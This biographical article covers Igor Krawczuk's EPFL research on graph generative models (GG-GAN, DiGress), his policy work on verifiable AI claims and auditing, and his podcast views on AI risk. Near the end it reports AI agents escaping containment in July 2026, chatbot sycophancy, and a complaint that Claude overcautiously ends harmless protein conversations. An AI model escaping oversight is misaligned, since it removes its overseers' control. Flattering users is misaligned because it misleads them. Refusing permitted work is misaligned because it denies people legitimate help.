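# Igor Krawczuk: machine-learning research at EPFL and work on AI safety

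## Career and public record

Igor Krawczuk is a machine-learning researcher who received his doctorate in 2024 from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. His thesis, *Graph generative deep learning models with an application to circuit topologies*, develops methods that could one day help software design electronic circuits. While working on it, he co-wrote two papers on how AI developers can give outsiders evidence that they act responsibly, and took on a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which small teams spend about three months on a project proposed by the team's lead. He has since worked at Adaptyv, a company in Lausanne that tests newly designed proteins.

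Most of this section comes from university records and lists of publications, and the lists do not agree. His page on dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, has 15 entries from 2019 to February 2025. It lacks his earliest work on memory chips and has only the preprint of a paper that appeared in *Science*. His Rankless profile, which uses the open database OpenAlex, includes the memory-chip work and the published *Science* paper but leaves out everything he published at machine-learning conferences in 2022 and 2023, so the chronology below draws on both.

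### From memory chips to policy papers

Krawczuk's earliest listed publication, written with Elmira Shahrabi and others in 2016, is a study of resistive memory, a kind of chip that stores a value as the electrical resistance of a thin layer of material. The study, listed on Rankless, examined how an extra metal layer and heat treatment affect memory cells made with hafnium oxide. A second paper, from 2019, was about using several such cells together as one "synapse", an adjustable number that a neural network learns during training. EPFL lists Yusuf Leblebici, a microelectronics professor who later became one of Krawczuk's two thesis supervisors, as a co-author on this work.

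By then Krawczuk had joined the Laboratory for Information and Inference Systems (LIONS), which Volkan Cevher heads. EPFL's *Our team* lists him there from 2019 to 2024. The university's records and the bibliographies do not list his earlier degrees, the month he began the doctorate or the position he held in 2016.

Krawczuk's first policy publication appeared in April 2020. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed ways for AI developers to back up their claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. It grew out of a workshop that some of its authors held in April 2019. Krawczuk is listed thirtieth of 59 authors, with EPFL as his only affiliation. After the five lead authors, the list runs roughly in order of contribution. It is hard to say which parts are his. According to a note on the first page, contributors wrote, researched or reviewed one or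 more sections, and those other than the lead authors do not necessarily endorse the whole report.

Krawczuk had a larger share in the short version. Twelve of the authors condensed and updated the report as *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, by Avin, Belfield and colleagues, which *Science* published on 10 December 2021. He was one of six who contributed equally. In the acknowledgements, several co-authors thank OpenAI or the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for funding, while Krawczuk credits a European Research Council grant called "time-data". So he seems to have written the paper as a university researcher rather than as staff at a policy institute or an AI company.

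Krawczuk's work on AI safety overlapped with his technical training. The 2020 report appeared within about a year of his arrival at LIONS. In 2021 he published the *Science* paper and GG-GAN, the first of the graph-generating methods in his thesis. In 2022 he published a journal article, written with Maxime Stauffer and others, on computer models of how public policy changes, and a conference paper on teaching a machine by imitation. He published the most technical work in 2023. dblp lists three of his papers at that year's ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, including DiGress, the second method in the thesis. That November he also co-authored the paper on Meditron-70B, a large language model for medicine.

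### The camp and the podcast

The AI Safety Camp project came in the last months before Krawczuk's thesis was due. In *AISC 2024*, a guide for people who wanted to join that year's teams, Pochinkov (2023) names Krawczuk as lead of "Towards realistic ODDs for foundation model based AI offerings". The project is the first entry in the guide, under the heading "To not build uncontrollable AI", and Krawczuk was looking for four to six people.

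The "foundation model" in the title is a large model trained on broad data and used in many different products. One language model might answer a shop's customers about late parcels and also help pupils with algebra, though nobody built it specifically for either job. ODD stands for operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. Krawczuk proposed giving products built on such models a fixed list of permitted uses, whereas the usual approach is to train a model out of one bad behaviour after another.

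In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, one of the camp's two organisers writes that would-be project leads apply each September, revise their proposals with the organisers in October, and interview applicants in December. The teams then work from mid-January to mid-April. On this calendar, Krawczuk would have been preparing the project through the autumn of 2023 and running it until about three months before his defence. The 2024 camp had 159 participants and was the largest the organisers had run.

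On 3 June 2024, while Krawczuk's thesis was still unpublished, Jacob Haimes released an interview with him, almost three hours long, on his podcast *Into AI Safety*. Haimes had drafted his own proposal for the same camp and had devoted an early episode to discussing it with Remmelt Ellen, the other organiser.

The notes to Into AI Safety's *Scaling Democracy w/ (Dr.) Igor Krawczuk* consist of chapter titles and more than a hundred links, and don't explain how he came to AI safety. The natural place to look for an explanation is the opening chapter, "Introducing Igor", which runs for between seven and eight minutes. Haimes put the links in the order in which the subjects came up, so they give a rough idea of where the talk began. The links before the second chapter include an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports into an algorithm in Rotterdam, followed by the LIONS laboratory,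 and two on symmetry in machine learning, which is central to Krawczuk's thesis. His research and a case of harm from a system already in use therefore seem to have come up almost together, but this is only weak evidence of which interested him first. The notes also link to an earlier interview with him and Carla Cremer.

### The doctorate

Krawczuk publicly defended his thesis on 12 July 2024. It is EPFL thesis number 9020 and is 163 pages long. Jean-Philippe Thiran presided over the jury, which included the thesis supervisors, Cevher and Leblebici. The examiners were Caglar Gulcehre, Christoph Studer and Karolis Martinkus. The degree is from EDEE, EPFL's doctoral school for electrical engineering, although nearly all of the thesis's methods come from machine learning.

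A graph, in the sense used in the title, is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. In a torch, for example, the battery, switch and bulb are three nodes, and the three wires that connect them in a loop are three edges. The graph shows only which parts are connected, not how long the wires are or where the bulb sits. Engineers call this pattern of connections the circuit's topology. Chemists can treat a molecule in the same way, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges.

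A generative model learns from examples to produce new examples of the same kind. One trained on a long list of village names will come up with names that sound right but belong to no village. Krawczuk's models learn from a collection of graphs and produce new ones that resemble the collection without copying it. The hope for circuit design is that such a model could propose wiring patterns, which other software could then check and improve.

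Circuits are a demanding application because they are large. According to Krawczuk's abstract, the best methods when the project started could learn graphs of a few dozen nodes at most, while even a toy circuit has hundreds. He presents the thesis as "over four years of work" towards closing that gap. GG-GAN reached hundreds of nodes and ran quickly. DiGress produced much better graphs but was far slower. A third method, which uses the way circuits divide into functional groups, recovered most of the speed. Krawczuk claims only that the thesis provides a building block for future design tools and "paves part of the way" to software that could learn the whole job of circuit design.

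No source explains why Krawczuk had two supervisors, but the subject probably required expertise both in training the models and in what a circuit designer would want from them. Cevher's laboratory covers the training. EPFL's *LIONS Alumni* lists the laboratory under machine learning, optimisation, signal and image processing, and data science, among other fields. Optimisation is the mathematics of finding the best setting of many adjustable numbers. Training a neural network is an optimisation problem in which the computer changes the network's numbers little by little to make its errors on the training examples as small as it can. Signal processing means recovering useful information from measurements. Krawczuk worked on that too, in a 2019 paper on faster MRI scans in which the system's own uncertainty guides what the scanner measures next.

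Leblebici covers the second, and Krawczuk had already published with him on memory chips. LIONS was also a reasonable place for a thesis about circuits. According to EPFL, two of its earlier doctoral students, Cosimo Aprile and Arda Uran, later became analog design engineers at the chip company Kandou Bus.

### Adaptyv and the work since 2024

The same page lists his next post as "Lead ML & Automation Engineer" at Adaptyv. It includes people who left the laboratory as late as 2026, so the list is fairly recent, though his entry may be older. Asimov Press' *How to Design Antibodies* describes the company as "a cloud lab for protein designers". Customers design a protein on a computer, and Adaptyv makes and measures it. For example, it has tested proteins designed by Anthropic's Claude models in its automated laboratory.

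He continued to work on AI risk after taking the job. In February 2025 he and 43 co-authors published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report led by Lewis Hammond on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. Rankless also lists him as a co-author of a 2025 paper on using deep learning to speed up a microscope for living cells.

*Why risk matters for protein binder design* (Cotet and Krawczuk, 2025) gives the clearest view of his work at the company. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a protein on the surface of a virus, where it might block infection. To improve a binder, a laboratory changes some of its building blocks, measures how well the new variants bind and tries again. At the paper's assumed cost of $150 per variant, a campaign that tests 96 variants and then 384 more costs $72,000.

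Bayesian optimisation helps choose which protein variants to measure when a laboratory can test only a limited number. A statistical model fitted to the variants measured so far predicts how well the untested ones will bind, with an uncertainty for each prediction. A selection rule then picks the next batch, balancing variants that look good against those whose binding is most uncertain. The laboratory measures the batch, the model is updated with the results, and the cycle repeats. Cotet and Krawczuk compared 72 versions of this procedure, combining three ways of encoding a protein as numbers, six statistical models and four selection rules. They did no new laboratory work, instead simulating campaigns on 11 existing datasets in which the variants had already been measured.

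Earlier comparisons had mostly ranked methods by their average result. That can mislead a company that will run only one campaign, since two methods with the same average may differ greatly in their worst runs. So the paper uses a measure from finance, conditional value at risk, which here means the average result over the worst 10% of runs. Ranking by this measure instead of the average changed the order of the methods, by an amount that varied with the protein. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.77 for one dataset and only 0.15 for another, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

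It is unclear whether choosing a method by its worst cases would save money. A simple analysis suggested savings of up to $16,000, but a stricter one found no statistically significant benefit. This is not very surprising, since the analysis rests on 20 runs and the worst tenth is only two of them. The paper states that the question needs many more runs, and its title claims more than this part of the evidence supports.

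Cotet and Krawczuk's other, firmer result is that methods did worse on proteins with strong epistasis, where the effect of one change depends on which other changes are present. A change that helps by itself may then do harm in combination, and a model trained on only a few variants can easily mispredict the result. Of all the properties they examined, epistasis best predicted both the risk and the cost of a campaign, and they recommend that a laboratory consider it before starting one.

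## Research on generating graphs and on training methods

### The numbering problem and GG-GAN

A computer usually stores a graph as a matrix, a square table with one row and one column per node. A 1 in row 3, column 7 means that an edge joins nodes 3 and 7, and a 0 means that no edge does. The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, and a different numbering usually gives a different matrix for the same graph. A graph with n nodes can be numbered in n! ways, or n × (n − 1) × … × 1, so up to n! matrices can represent it. The number of possible numberings is 6 for three nodes, about 3.6 million for ten, and a 158-digit number for 100.

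A model that treated each table as a separate object would have to learn the same circuit many times. One way to avoid this is to train on many random renumberings of each example. Another is to fix the order by a rule of thumb, as in methods that build a graph one node at a time. Romano, Grassia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProtoGuide* that the choice of order can then affect the method's speed and what it learns.

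Because circuits are so large, Krawczuk avoided both workarounds and kept strictly to permutation equivariance, which means that relabelling a graph's nodes relabels the model's output in the same way and changes nothing else. If an equivariant model gives a 0.8 chance of a wire between battery and switch, it gives the same chance whether the battery is node 1 or node 3, so what it learns from one numbering applies to all the others.

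GG-GAN, the first method in the thesis, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into graphs, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real graphs, which pushes the generator to produce more convincing ones. According to Krawczuk's abstract, GG-GAN was the first purely equivariant GAN. What he calls the collision problem, a term the abstract does not explain, had held back earlier equivariant generators. He reports that experiments isolated the problem and that GG-GAN eases it while remaining equivariant. The computation needed to run the model grew only in proportion to the size of the graph.

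The weakness of a GAN is that it has no easily computable likelihood, the probability that the model would produce a particular graph. The generator can produce a thousand circuits with no indication of which are typical and which are flukes. Krawczuk gives the example of reinforcement learning, where this matters because a likelihood could help guide and evaluate a software agent that tries designs and learns from their scores.

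### DiGress

The second method, DiGress, provides a lower bound on the likelihood. *DiGress* (Vignac, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2022) lists Vignac and Krawczuk as equal contributors. Clément Vignac was a doctoral student in another EPFL laboratory, and DiGress is also part of his thesis, *Equivariant Neural Architectures for Representing and Generating Graphs*.

DiGress is a discrete diffusion model that generates graphs. It gives a category to every node, such as carbon or oxygen, and to every pair of nodes, with "no edge" as one of the options. Noise switches these categories at random, which still leaves a valid graph, and the model is trained to undo the changes. Earlier diffusion models for graphs added random decimals to every entry of the graph's matrix, following the method used in image generators. Most pairs of nodes in a typical graph have no edge, but this noise slightly connects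 every pair, so loops are no longer well defined.

A transition matrix gives the probability that each category turns into each other one:

Q = αI + β1m′

Here β is 1 − α, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every category unchanged. The 1 is a column of ones, and m′ is a row with the frequency of each category in the training data. At each step, a pair keeps its category with probability α and otherwise draws one at random, with common categories more likely than rare ones. Many small steps combine into a matrix of the same form, so the computer can go straight to any level of noise during training.

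Uniform noise, the simpler choice, draws all categories with equal probability. Suppose that 495 of the 4,950 node pairs in a 100-node graph, or 10%, have an edge, and that the noise has left half the signal, so α is 0.5 overall. With noise matched to the data, an edge remains with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and an empty pair gains an edge with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. With uniform noise, these probabilities are 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

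| Expected number | Noise matched to the data | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original edges that remain | 495 × 0.55 ≈ 272 | 495 × 0.75 ≈ 371 |
| False edges | 4,455 × 0.05 ≈ 223 | 4,455 × 0.25 ≈ 1,114 |
| All edges | 495 | 1,485 |

Uniform noise preserves more of the original edges than matched noise, but three out of four edges in the noisy graph are false. Including missing edges, the model has about 1,238 pairs to correct, compared with 446 under matched noise. This gap widens as more noise is added. Pure uniform noise has 2,475 edges, five times as many as the original graph, and a model that starts from there uses many of its steps to remove the excess.

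A neural network learns to reverse the noise. Its input is a noisy graph, and its output is a probability for every category at every node and pair of the clean original. Networks of this type have trouble recognising simple patterns such as loops, so DiGress counts the short loops by formula and adds the counts to the input. Training tries to minimise this loss:

loss = (sum of errors over all nodes) + λ × (sum of errors over all pairs)

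Each error is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right category. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3. The number λ sets how much the pairs count relative to the nodes. Renumbering the nodes only changes the order of the errors in the sum, so the loss stays the same. Because the network is also equivariant, the numbering of the nodes in the training graphs has no effect on what the model learns.

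To generate a graph, DiGress picks a number of nodes from the sizes in the training data and gives every node and every pair of nodes a random category. The network then predicts the clean graph. The first prediction is usually poor, so DiGress removes the noise gradually. It combines the prediction with the known noise probabilities, draws a slightly less noisy graph and feeds that back to the network, by default 500 times.

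Design work also requires some control over the result, which DiGress can provide with a second network that predicts a property of the finished graph from the noisy one and steers each step towards a target value. In a test on small molecules, this cut the average error on the dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly charge is spread, from 1.71 to 0.81, though the remaining error was still sizeable.

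### Results in 2022

Vignac and colleagues tested DiGress on two sets of 200 artificial graphs each. One contains 64-node planar graphs, which can be drawn without edges crossing. The other contains graphs of up to 200 nodes from a stochastic block model, a random method that produces groups of nodes with many edges inside them and few between them. The main score is the share of generated graphs that follow the rules of the set, differ from each other and are not copies of training graphs. On planar graphs, DiGress scored 75%, against 25% for the best earlier method. On the block-model graphs, it scored 74%, against 53% for the best earlier method and 25% for GG-GAN.

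A version with the same network but continuous noise in place of category changes scored 0% on both sets, which is strong evidence that the discrete noise made the difference. The evidence that matching the noise to the data helps is weaker. On a set of small molecules with their hydrogen atoms included, the share of chemically valid results rose from 89.8% with uniform noise to 92.3% with matched noise, but the margins of error overlap, and a stricter measure of stability fell slightly. Adding the loop counts and other extra inputs produced a clear improvement, to 95.4%.

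DiGress was also the first model to generate whole molecules at once, without ready-made fragments, after training on more than a million examples. On MOSES, a set of drug-like molecules, 85.7% of its output was valid. GraphINVENT, which builds molecules step by step and has built-in rules to keep them valid, reached 96.4%, though DiGress did better on most other measures. On GuacaMol, a set of 1.3 million larger molecules, 85.2% of its output was valid, and DiGress scored 68 out of 100 for overall similarity to real molecules. An older model that writes molecules as strings of text scored 91. The test accounts for part of that gap, because about 20% of the training molecules cannot be converted to a graph and back.

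The graphs in these large collections are small. *H-GLow* (2026), a later paper on graph generation, reports that GuacaMol molecules have about 28 atoms on average and 88 at most. The block-model graphs, with up to 200 nodes, came closest to the size of a toy circuit.

### Splitting graphs into communities

DiGress is slow because it processes every pair of nodes in every layer of the network at every step. A graph of 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs and one of 1,000 nodes has 499,500, so a graph with ten times as many nodes takes about a hundred times as much computation.

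The third method in the thesis reduces this work by using communities, which are groups of nodes with many connections inside the group and few to the rest of the graph, such as the functional groups in a circuit. The workshop paper *Multi-Resolution Graph Diffusion* (Karami, Krawczuk and Cevher, 2024) appears to describe the same method. The model first generates a small parent graph that represents the communities and how the edges are distributed among them. It uses this graph to fill in each community and then the connections between communities. It can repeat the process at finer and finer levels, and it remains permutation equivariant throughout. Different machines can work on different parts at the same time.

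*Scalable Hierarchical Graph Generation via Soft Community Structure* (2026) allows edges between communities only where they join selected "bridge" nodes, on the assumption that these edges attach near the boundary of a community. This limits the number of node pairs the method has to consider. For example, a graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs. If it splits into 20 communities of 50, each community has 1,225 pairs, which makes 24,500 in all, or about a twentieth of the total. The other 475,000 pairs cross between communities, and a method that worked through all of them in full would lose most of the saving from the split.

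Krawczuk's abstract describes the community method as "orders of magnitude faster" than DiGress in both training and generation, with nearly the same ability to model complex graphs. Taken literally, that means at least 100 times faster. The abstract gives no exact figure and no results for circuits, so it is hard to tell how much faster the method would be on real designs.

*SaGess* (Limnios, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2023) applies DiGress to large networks in another way. It cuts one network into thousands of small overlapping pieces, trains DiGress on them, and merges the pieces DiGress generates until the result has as many edges as the original. Each node keeps its identity from the original network, so the software can match nodes when it joins the pieces. The method is therefore better suited to making a synthetic version of one network, such as a company's email traffic, than to generating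 new circuits.

### What has overtaken DiGress

Other researchers have cut the number of steps. *DeFoG* (2024) uses flow matching, a technique related to diffusion. It scored 99.5% on the planar graphs and 90% on the block-model graphs, and 92.8% of its MOSES molecules were valid. With a tenth of DiGress's 500 steps, it produced more valid molecules than DiGress did. *Efficient Graph Generation via Direct Prediction and Flow Matching* (2026) reports better results than DiGress and other models on most measures, also with at most a tenth of their steps. Its method needs as few as 15 steps on two of the datasets. *Vasicek Graph Diffusion Model* (2026) reports that 95% of the molecules DiGress generated were valid, compared with 99% for DeFoG.

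DiGress is clearly no longer the best model of its kind, but the size of the gap is less certain. *Graph Energy Matching* (2026) lists it at 60% on the block-model graphs under DeFoG's test procedure, compared with 74% in the original DiGress paper. The same work finds that 85% of DiGress's planar graphs are valid, compared with 95% for its own model, although DiGress's are more novel. The planar test is also narrow. *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that all 200 graphs have the same size and come from the same geometric construction, so a score near 100% is weak evidence of how well a model generates planar graphs in general.

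Researchers still build on DiGress in 2026. Romano and colleagues steer the output of a trained DiGress model towards a chosen type of real-world network without changing the model. The share of generated graphs that a classifier assigned to the intended type rose from 73.6% to 83.8%. *H-GLow* follows the data preparation that DiGress and its successors used, and several of the newer papers include DiGress in their comparisons.

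### Two papers on training

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, identify an error in the theory behind a standard defence against adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. In adversarial training, the computer searches for the most harmful small change to each training image, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), and then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the changed image. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), had argued that this also reduces the worst-case error, the error under whichever change is most harmful. That can fail when several changes are equally harmful, because an adjustment against one may make another worse. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*,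 gives an example in which the error is x × δ. Training sets x, and an attacker then picks δ between −1 and 1. At x = 0 every δ gives an error of 0. Training against δ = 1 pushes x down, say to −0.1, and the attacker switches to δ = −1 for an error of 0.1. The paper's remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), finds several harmful changes and combines the adjustments against them. Here the adjustments against 1 and −1 cancel, so x stays at 0, where the worst-case error is lowest. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, DDi made some networks robust faster in early training and was more stable, but PGD still worked better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, two very common components. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) later adapted DDi to text.

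Krawczuk was one of four equal contributors to the other paper, *Distributed Extra-gradient with Optimal Complexity and Communication Guarantees* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2023), on training with several processors at once. It deals with problems such as training GANs, where two networks have opposing goals and simple training steps can go round in circles. The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, calculates the best direction from there, and uses it for the real step. When several processors share the work, they have to exchange long lists of numbers at every step, which can take longer than the calculations. The paper's method, Q-GenX, randomly rounds the numbers before sending them, so that they are right on average. If the only permitted values are 0 and 1, for example, it sends 0.3 as a 1 three times out of ten. It also adapts the permitted values to the data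 during training. The authors prove that for a broad class of problems the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, or to 1/T if the noise in the measurements fades near the solution and a further condition holds. Halving the error then takes four times as many steps in the first case and twice as many in the second. The kind of noise doesn't have to be specified in advance, and adding processors speeds the method up. In a small test training an image-generating GAN on three machines, rounding from 32 bits to 4 saved about 8% of the time with little effect on image quality. The authors expect larger savings on larger problems but did not test any.

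## Policy papers and public views on AI risk

### Claims that outsiders can check

By 2019 more than 80 organisations had adopted ethics principles for AI, according to a study that Avin and colleagues cite. Such principles earn little trust by themselves because, as Brundage and colleagues point out in their 2020 report, they are not binding and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows them. The report notes that airline passengers trust the laws, institutions and technology behind an aircraft maker rather than its publicity about safety.

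The report's remedy is the verifiable claim, a falsifiable statement by an AI developer that others can check against evidence. For example, if a company that translates confidential documents says "We delete every document within 24 hours", an inspector can look for a document on the second day. "We take your privacy seriously" isn't verifiable, because nothing an inspector found could contradict it. The report counts any evidence that makes a claim more or less likely to be true as verification, whereas in computing the word often means a mathematical proof that a program has some property.

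A developer may want to make such claims but have no way to support them, so the report recommends ten mechanisms. Four concern institutions and are meant to change people's incentives. Three concern software and help outsiders examine a particular system. The other three concern hardware. One of these is for governments to fund more computing power for university researchers, who otherwise cannot test companies' claims about very large models.

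Brundage and colleagues do not expect verification to be enough, because some important claims cannot be verified and a developer could prove everything it says and still have bad values. They think governments and standards bodies also have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

### Auditing and incident sharing

The *Science* paper dropped the hardware mechanisms and kept the other seven. Four of these are mainly practices for developers to adopt. Red teams attack a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. Audit trails record how the developer built and assessed the system, including where all the training data came from. Interpretability researchers try to explain why a system gave a particular output. Privacy-preserving methods limit what a developer learns about individuals, for example by training a shared model on data that never leave people's phones.

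The remaining mechanisms involve outsiders. Under a bounty scheme, a developer pays people who find flaws in a released system, as Twitter did in July 2021 for biases in its image-cropping algorithm. Third-party auditing and incident sharing require more cooperation than bounties do.

In an audit, the developer shares information it can't publish, such as users' data, with an independent auditor. The auditor tells the public whether the developer's claims are true, or releases the information in anonymous or aggregated form. Sometimes the auditor doesn't need to see the raw data. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. An auditor could use it to learn how often a bank's system rejects men and women without reading any customer's file. Using an independent auditor also avoids some of the competition-law problems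 that can arise when rival companies work together.

A developer has reasons not to be the first to undergo an audit. An audit costs money and may turn up something embarrassing, while a competitor that skips it avoids both. Passing may also bring little benefit, because there are often no agreed technical standards to meet. Avin and colleagues want standard audit trails, independent assessments of risk, and checks against guidelines and regulations. They also say that failing an audit must have real consequences and that auditors need strong incentives to report accurately. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, so it matters who pays. The 2020 report left that question open and recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund audits.

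Incident sharing is a clearer case of a similar problem. A developer that reports a failure helps others avoid it but damages its own reputation, and it can't be sure that its competitors will report theirs. In an invented example with two developers, each loses 2 points by reporting and gains 3 points from the other's report. Both end up 1 point ahead if both report, but each does better by not reporting, whatever the other does.

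| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | A +1, B +1 | A −2, B +3 |
| A stays silent | A +3, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

A is better off silent whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore stay silent and gain nothing, although each would have gained a point if both had reported.

The paper suggests that reporting could become compulsory. Until then, developers could report anonymously to a trusted third party, which would remove identifying details and share the rest. Developers would lose less by reporting, but they would still have an incentive to stay silent. If reporting reduces A's payoff by 0.5 points instead of 2, A gets 2.5 by reporting alongside B but 3 by staying silent. Anonymous reporting would probably work better if only developers that contributed reports could read the others'.

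In 2021 the closest equivalent to such a scheme was the AI Incident Database of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. The database drew on public sources as well as reports from developers. The European Commission had also included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors in its proposed AI regulation. The EU adopted the regulation in 2024, and Article 55 requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office.

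Specialists still regard both mechanisms as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders in industry, government and civil society. It ranked trusted systems for sharing information and incidents as the second most important priority, and protocols for auditing AI companies as the seventh. The auditing result calls for some caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells audits, and helped design the method, as they disclose. The ranking is also about security, such as model theft, whereas the *Science* paper covers many kinds of harm, including unfair decisions.

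### Alignment as a political problem

The *Science* paper mostly does not cover developers' motives, but they are central to what Krawczuk has said in public since. His 2024 interview with Haimes has chapters on alignment, threat models, emergence, biological risk and the open release of models, but the notes from Into AI Safety do not give his position on any of them. Except on open release, his views are clearer from an earlier podcast interview and from muckrAIkers, which he hosts with Haimes and which was still running in late 2026.

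Krawczuk appeared on episode *#99* of Machine Learning Street Talk (2023) with Carla Cremer, who has written about making decisions on extreme risks more democratic. According to the episode's description, they argued that AI risk is an old problem of politics, power and control with known solutions. They also wanted threat models, or accounts of how harm could occur, to be based on empirical work.

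The host, Tim Scarfe, had read a draft paper by Krawczuk called "Why I Do Not Worry About AGI Risk". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most tasks. In Scarfe's summary, the draft says that alignment is either not a problem or the same problem as three that people already study: the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates work and can't fully watch how it is done; social choice, the problem of combining many people's conflicting wishes into one decision; and good corporate governance. Krawczuk also rejected the idea that people could plausibly lose control of an AGI in a way that threatened humanity's existence.

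A listener's machine-made transcripts of parts of the Machine Learning Street Talk episode don't name the speakers, but one is evidently Krawczuk, because he talks about his own laboratory. He calls the framing of AI risk as a technical problem "extremely overblown". He says the most competent researchers he knows work on safety and fairness by making small improvements with existing tools. He expects AI to bring lawsuits, regulation and political debate, much as personal data did before the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. He says that treating the technology as wholly new is good marketing for the companies that sell it. He is also glad that other people take the risk more seriously than he does.

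Nate Soares, who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, disputes the premise. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he says that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them and have very little ability to make them care about good things. If he is right, the comparison with politics fails in an important way. The landlord's arrangement works because she knows the agent wants money and because a court can enforce the contract. Neither would help much with a system that could evade its overseers and whose aims nobody had chosen. Krawczuk's position is stronger for systems that their owners can still monitor and switch off, where the main question is what the owners want.

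In late July 2026, several AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them. One OpenAI model spent a week loose inside the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The description of the muckrAIkers episode on these events calls the agents' leashes "very loose", which suggests an ordinary security failure and would fit Krawczuk's view. But Soares's argument would also lead one to expect systems that do things nobody asked for.

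Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine-learning researcher, also co-wrote the 2020 report, which did not require its contributors to share Krawczuk's views on AI risk. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio writes that he has spent a lot of time on catastrophic AI risks and ways to reduce them.

### Chatbots that seem like people

By 2025 Krawczuk had gone from doubting the usual account of AI risk to arguing that much of AI safety does harm. In muckrAIkers' *The Co-opting of Safety*, from August that year, the hosts argued that technology companies had taken over the word "safety", and they contrasted alignment with safety engineering. Krawczuk takes the argument further in muckrAIkers' *AI Safety for Who?*, saying that the current wave of sycophancy, chatbots' habit of flattering and agreeing with their users, would not exist without AI safety.

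His reasoning starts from the idea that an AI system is an intelligence whose values have to match ours. He says the only way to check this is to see whether the system behaves as a person would in situations we can imagine ourselves in, so developers train it to write like a person. Before this training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, which constantly reminds users that it is an autocomplete. Afterwards it says "I" and answers questions. People easily take it for a person, as they did in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned users' statements back into questions. Some then trust it too much, and a few suffer a mental-health crisis.

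Haimes objected to the word "cause", because such crises usually have several causes, including genetics and upbringing. Krawczuk accepted this but maintained that, without the chatbot, a particular person would probably not have had that episode at that time.

The claim about AI safety is harder to defend. Krawczuk himself says that developers train models to follow instructions because this makes them much more useful, and that companies want to keep users engaged. Either would be reason enough for a company to build a friendly chatbot, even if it had no interest in alignment. Nothing in the episode shows which explanation is right. His point about design is more persuasive because it does not depend on who is to blame. An interface that showed the other words a model could have chosen would probably seem less like a person, although Haimes doubted that this would be enough.

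*What just happened?*, an essay from within the field, makes a related criticism. It argues that alignment researchers played a major role in making AI more capable and helped the leading companies towards AGI in the name of safety. The essay is about the speed of progress, while Krawczuk is more concerned with who benefits. In his view, AI safety protects the owners of AI systems at their users' expense. He would give each product a clear purpose and make its provider liable for harm, an idea close to his proposal for AI Safety Camp. He also recommends political pressure and mentions noyb, a European group that campaigns for enforcement of the GDPR.

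Krawczuk's remarks on biological risk are brief and mostly about filters. Citing a blog post by the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht, he complained that Anthropic's Claude may shut down a harmless conversation about proteins in case the user is a terrorist, yet keep talking to someone who mentions suicide. Haimes replied that Anthropic had recently given Claude a way to end such conversations. Krawczuk thought a prominent warning and a helpline number would be better. Haimes agreed on the need for a prepared response but said its wording needed care.

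The case for strict filters is that even one successful attack could kill a great many people. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* concludes that releasing models capable enough to help with biological weapons, in a form that anyone can download and run, would lead to a high expected number of deaths while defences such as the screening of DNA orders remain weak. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also finds human misuse more troubling than an AI takeover, and takes how quickly Claude Fable "seizes up" as a sign of how worried Anthropic is about bioterrorism. These arguments don't address Krawczuk's complaint about suicide, because a company can filter both kinds of conversation.

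### A change of mind about coding tools

In December 2025, Krawczuk changed his mind about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In muckrAIkers' *AI Skeptic PWNED by Facts and Logic*, he says the latest version had become useful to him. At work, he and his colleagues had given an AI model a data file from a laboratory instrument, with no column headings and only the file name as a clue. They asked it to make something with the data, and it produced a reasonable viewer on the first attempt.

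He had expected errors to pile up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%, so a small gain in reliability per step can make an unreliable model usable for long tasks.

Krawczuk concluded that AI can take over what he calls rote tasks, given enough investment. These tasks may differ each time but follow a familiar path, so a person can do them without much thought. Building a standard website database from a finished specification is a rote task, but working out that specification with the customer is not. He expected programmers to spend more time writing specifications and checking the results, as they would when supervising interns.

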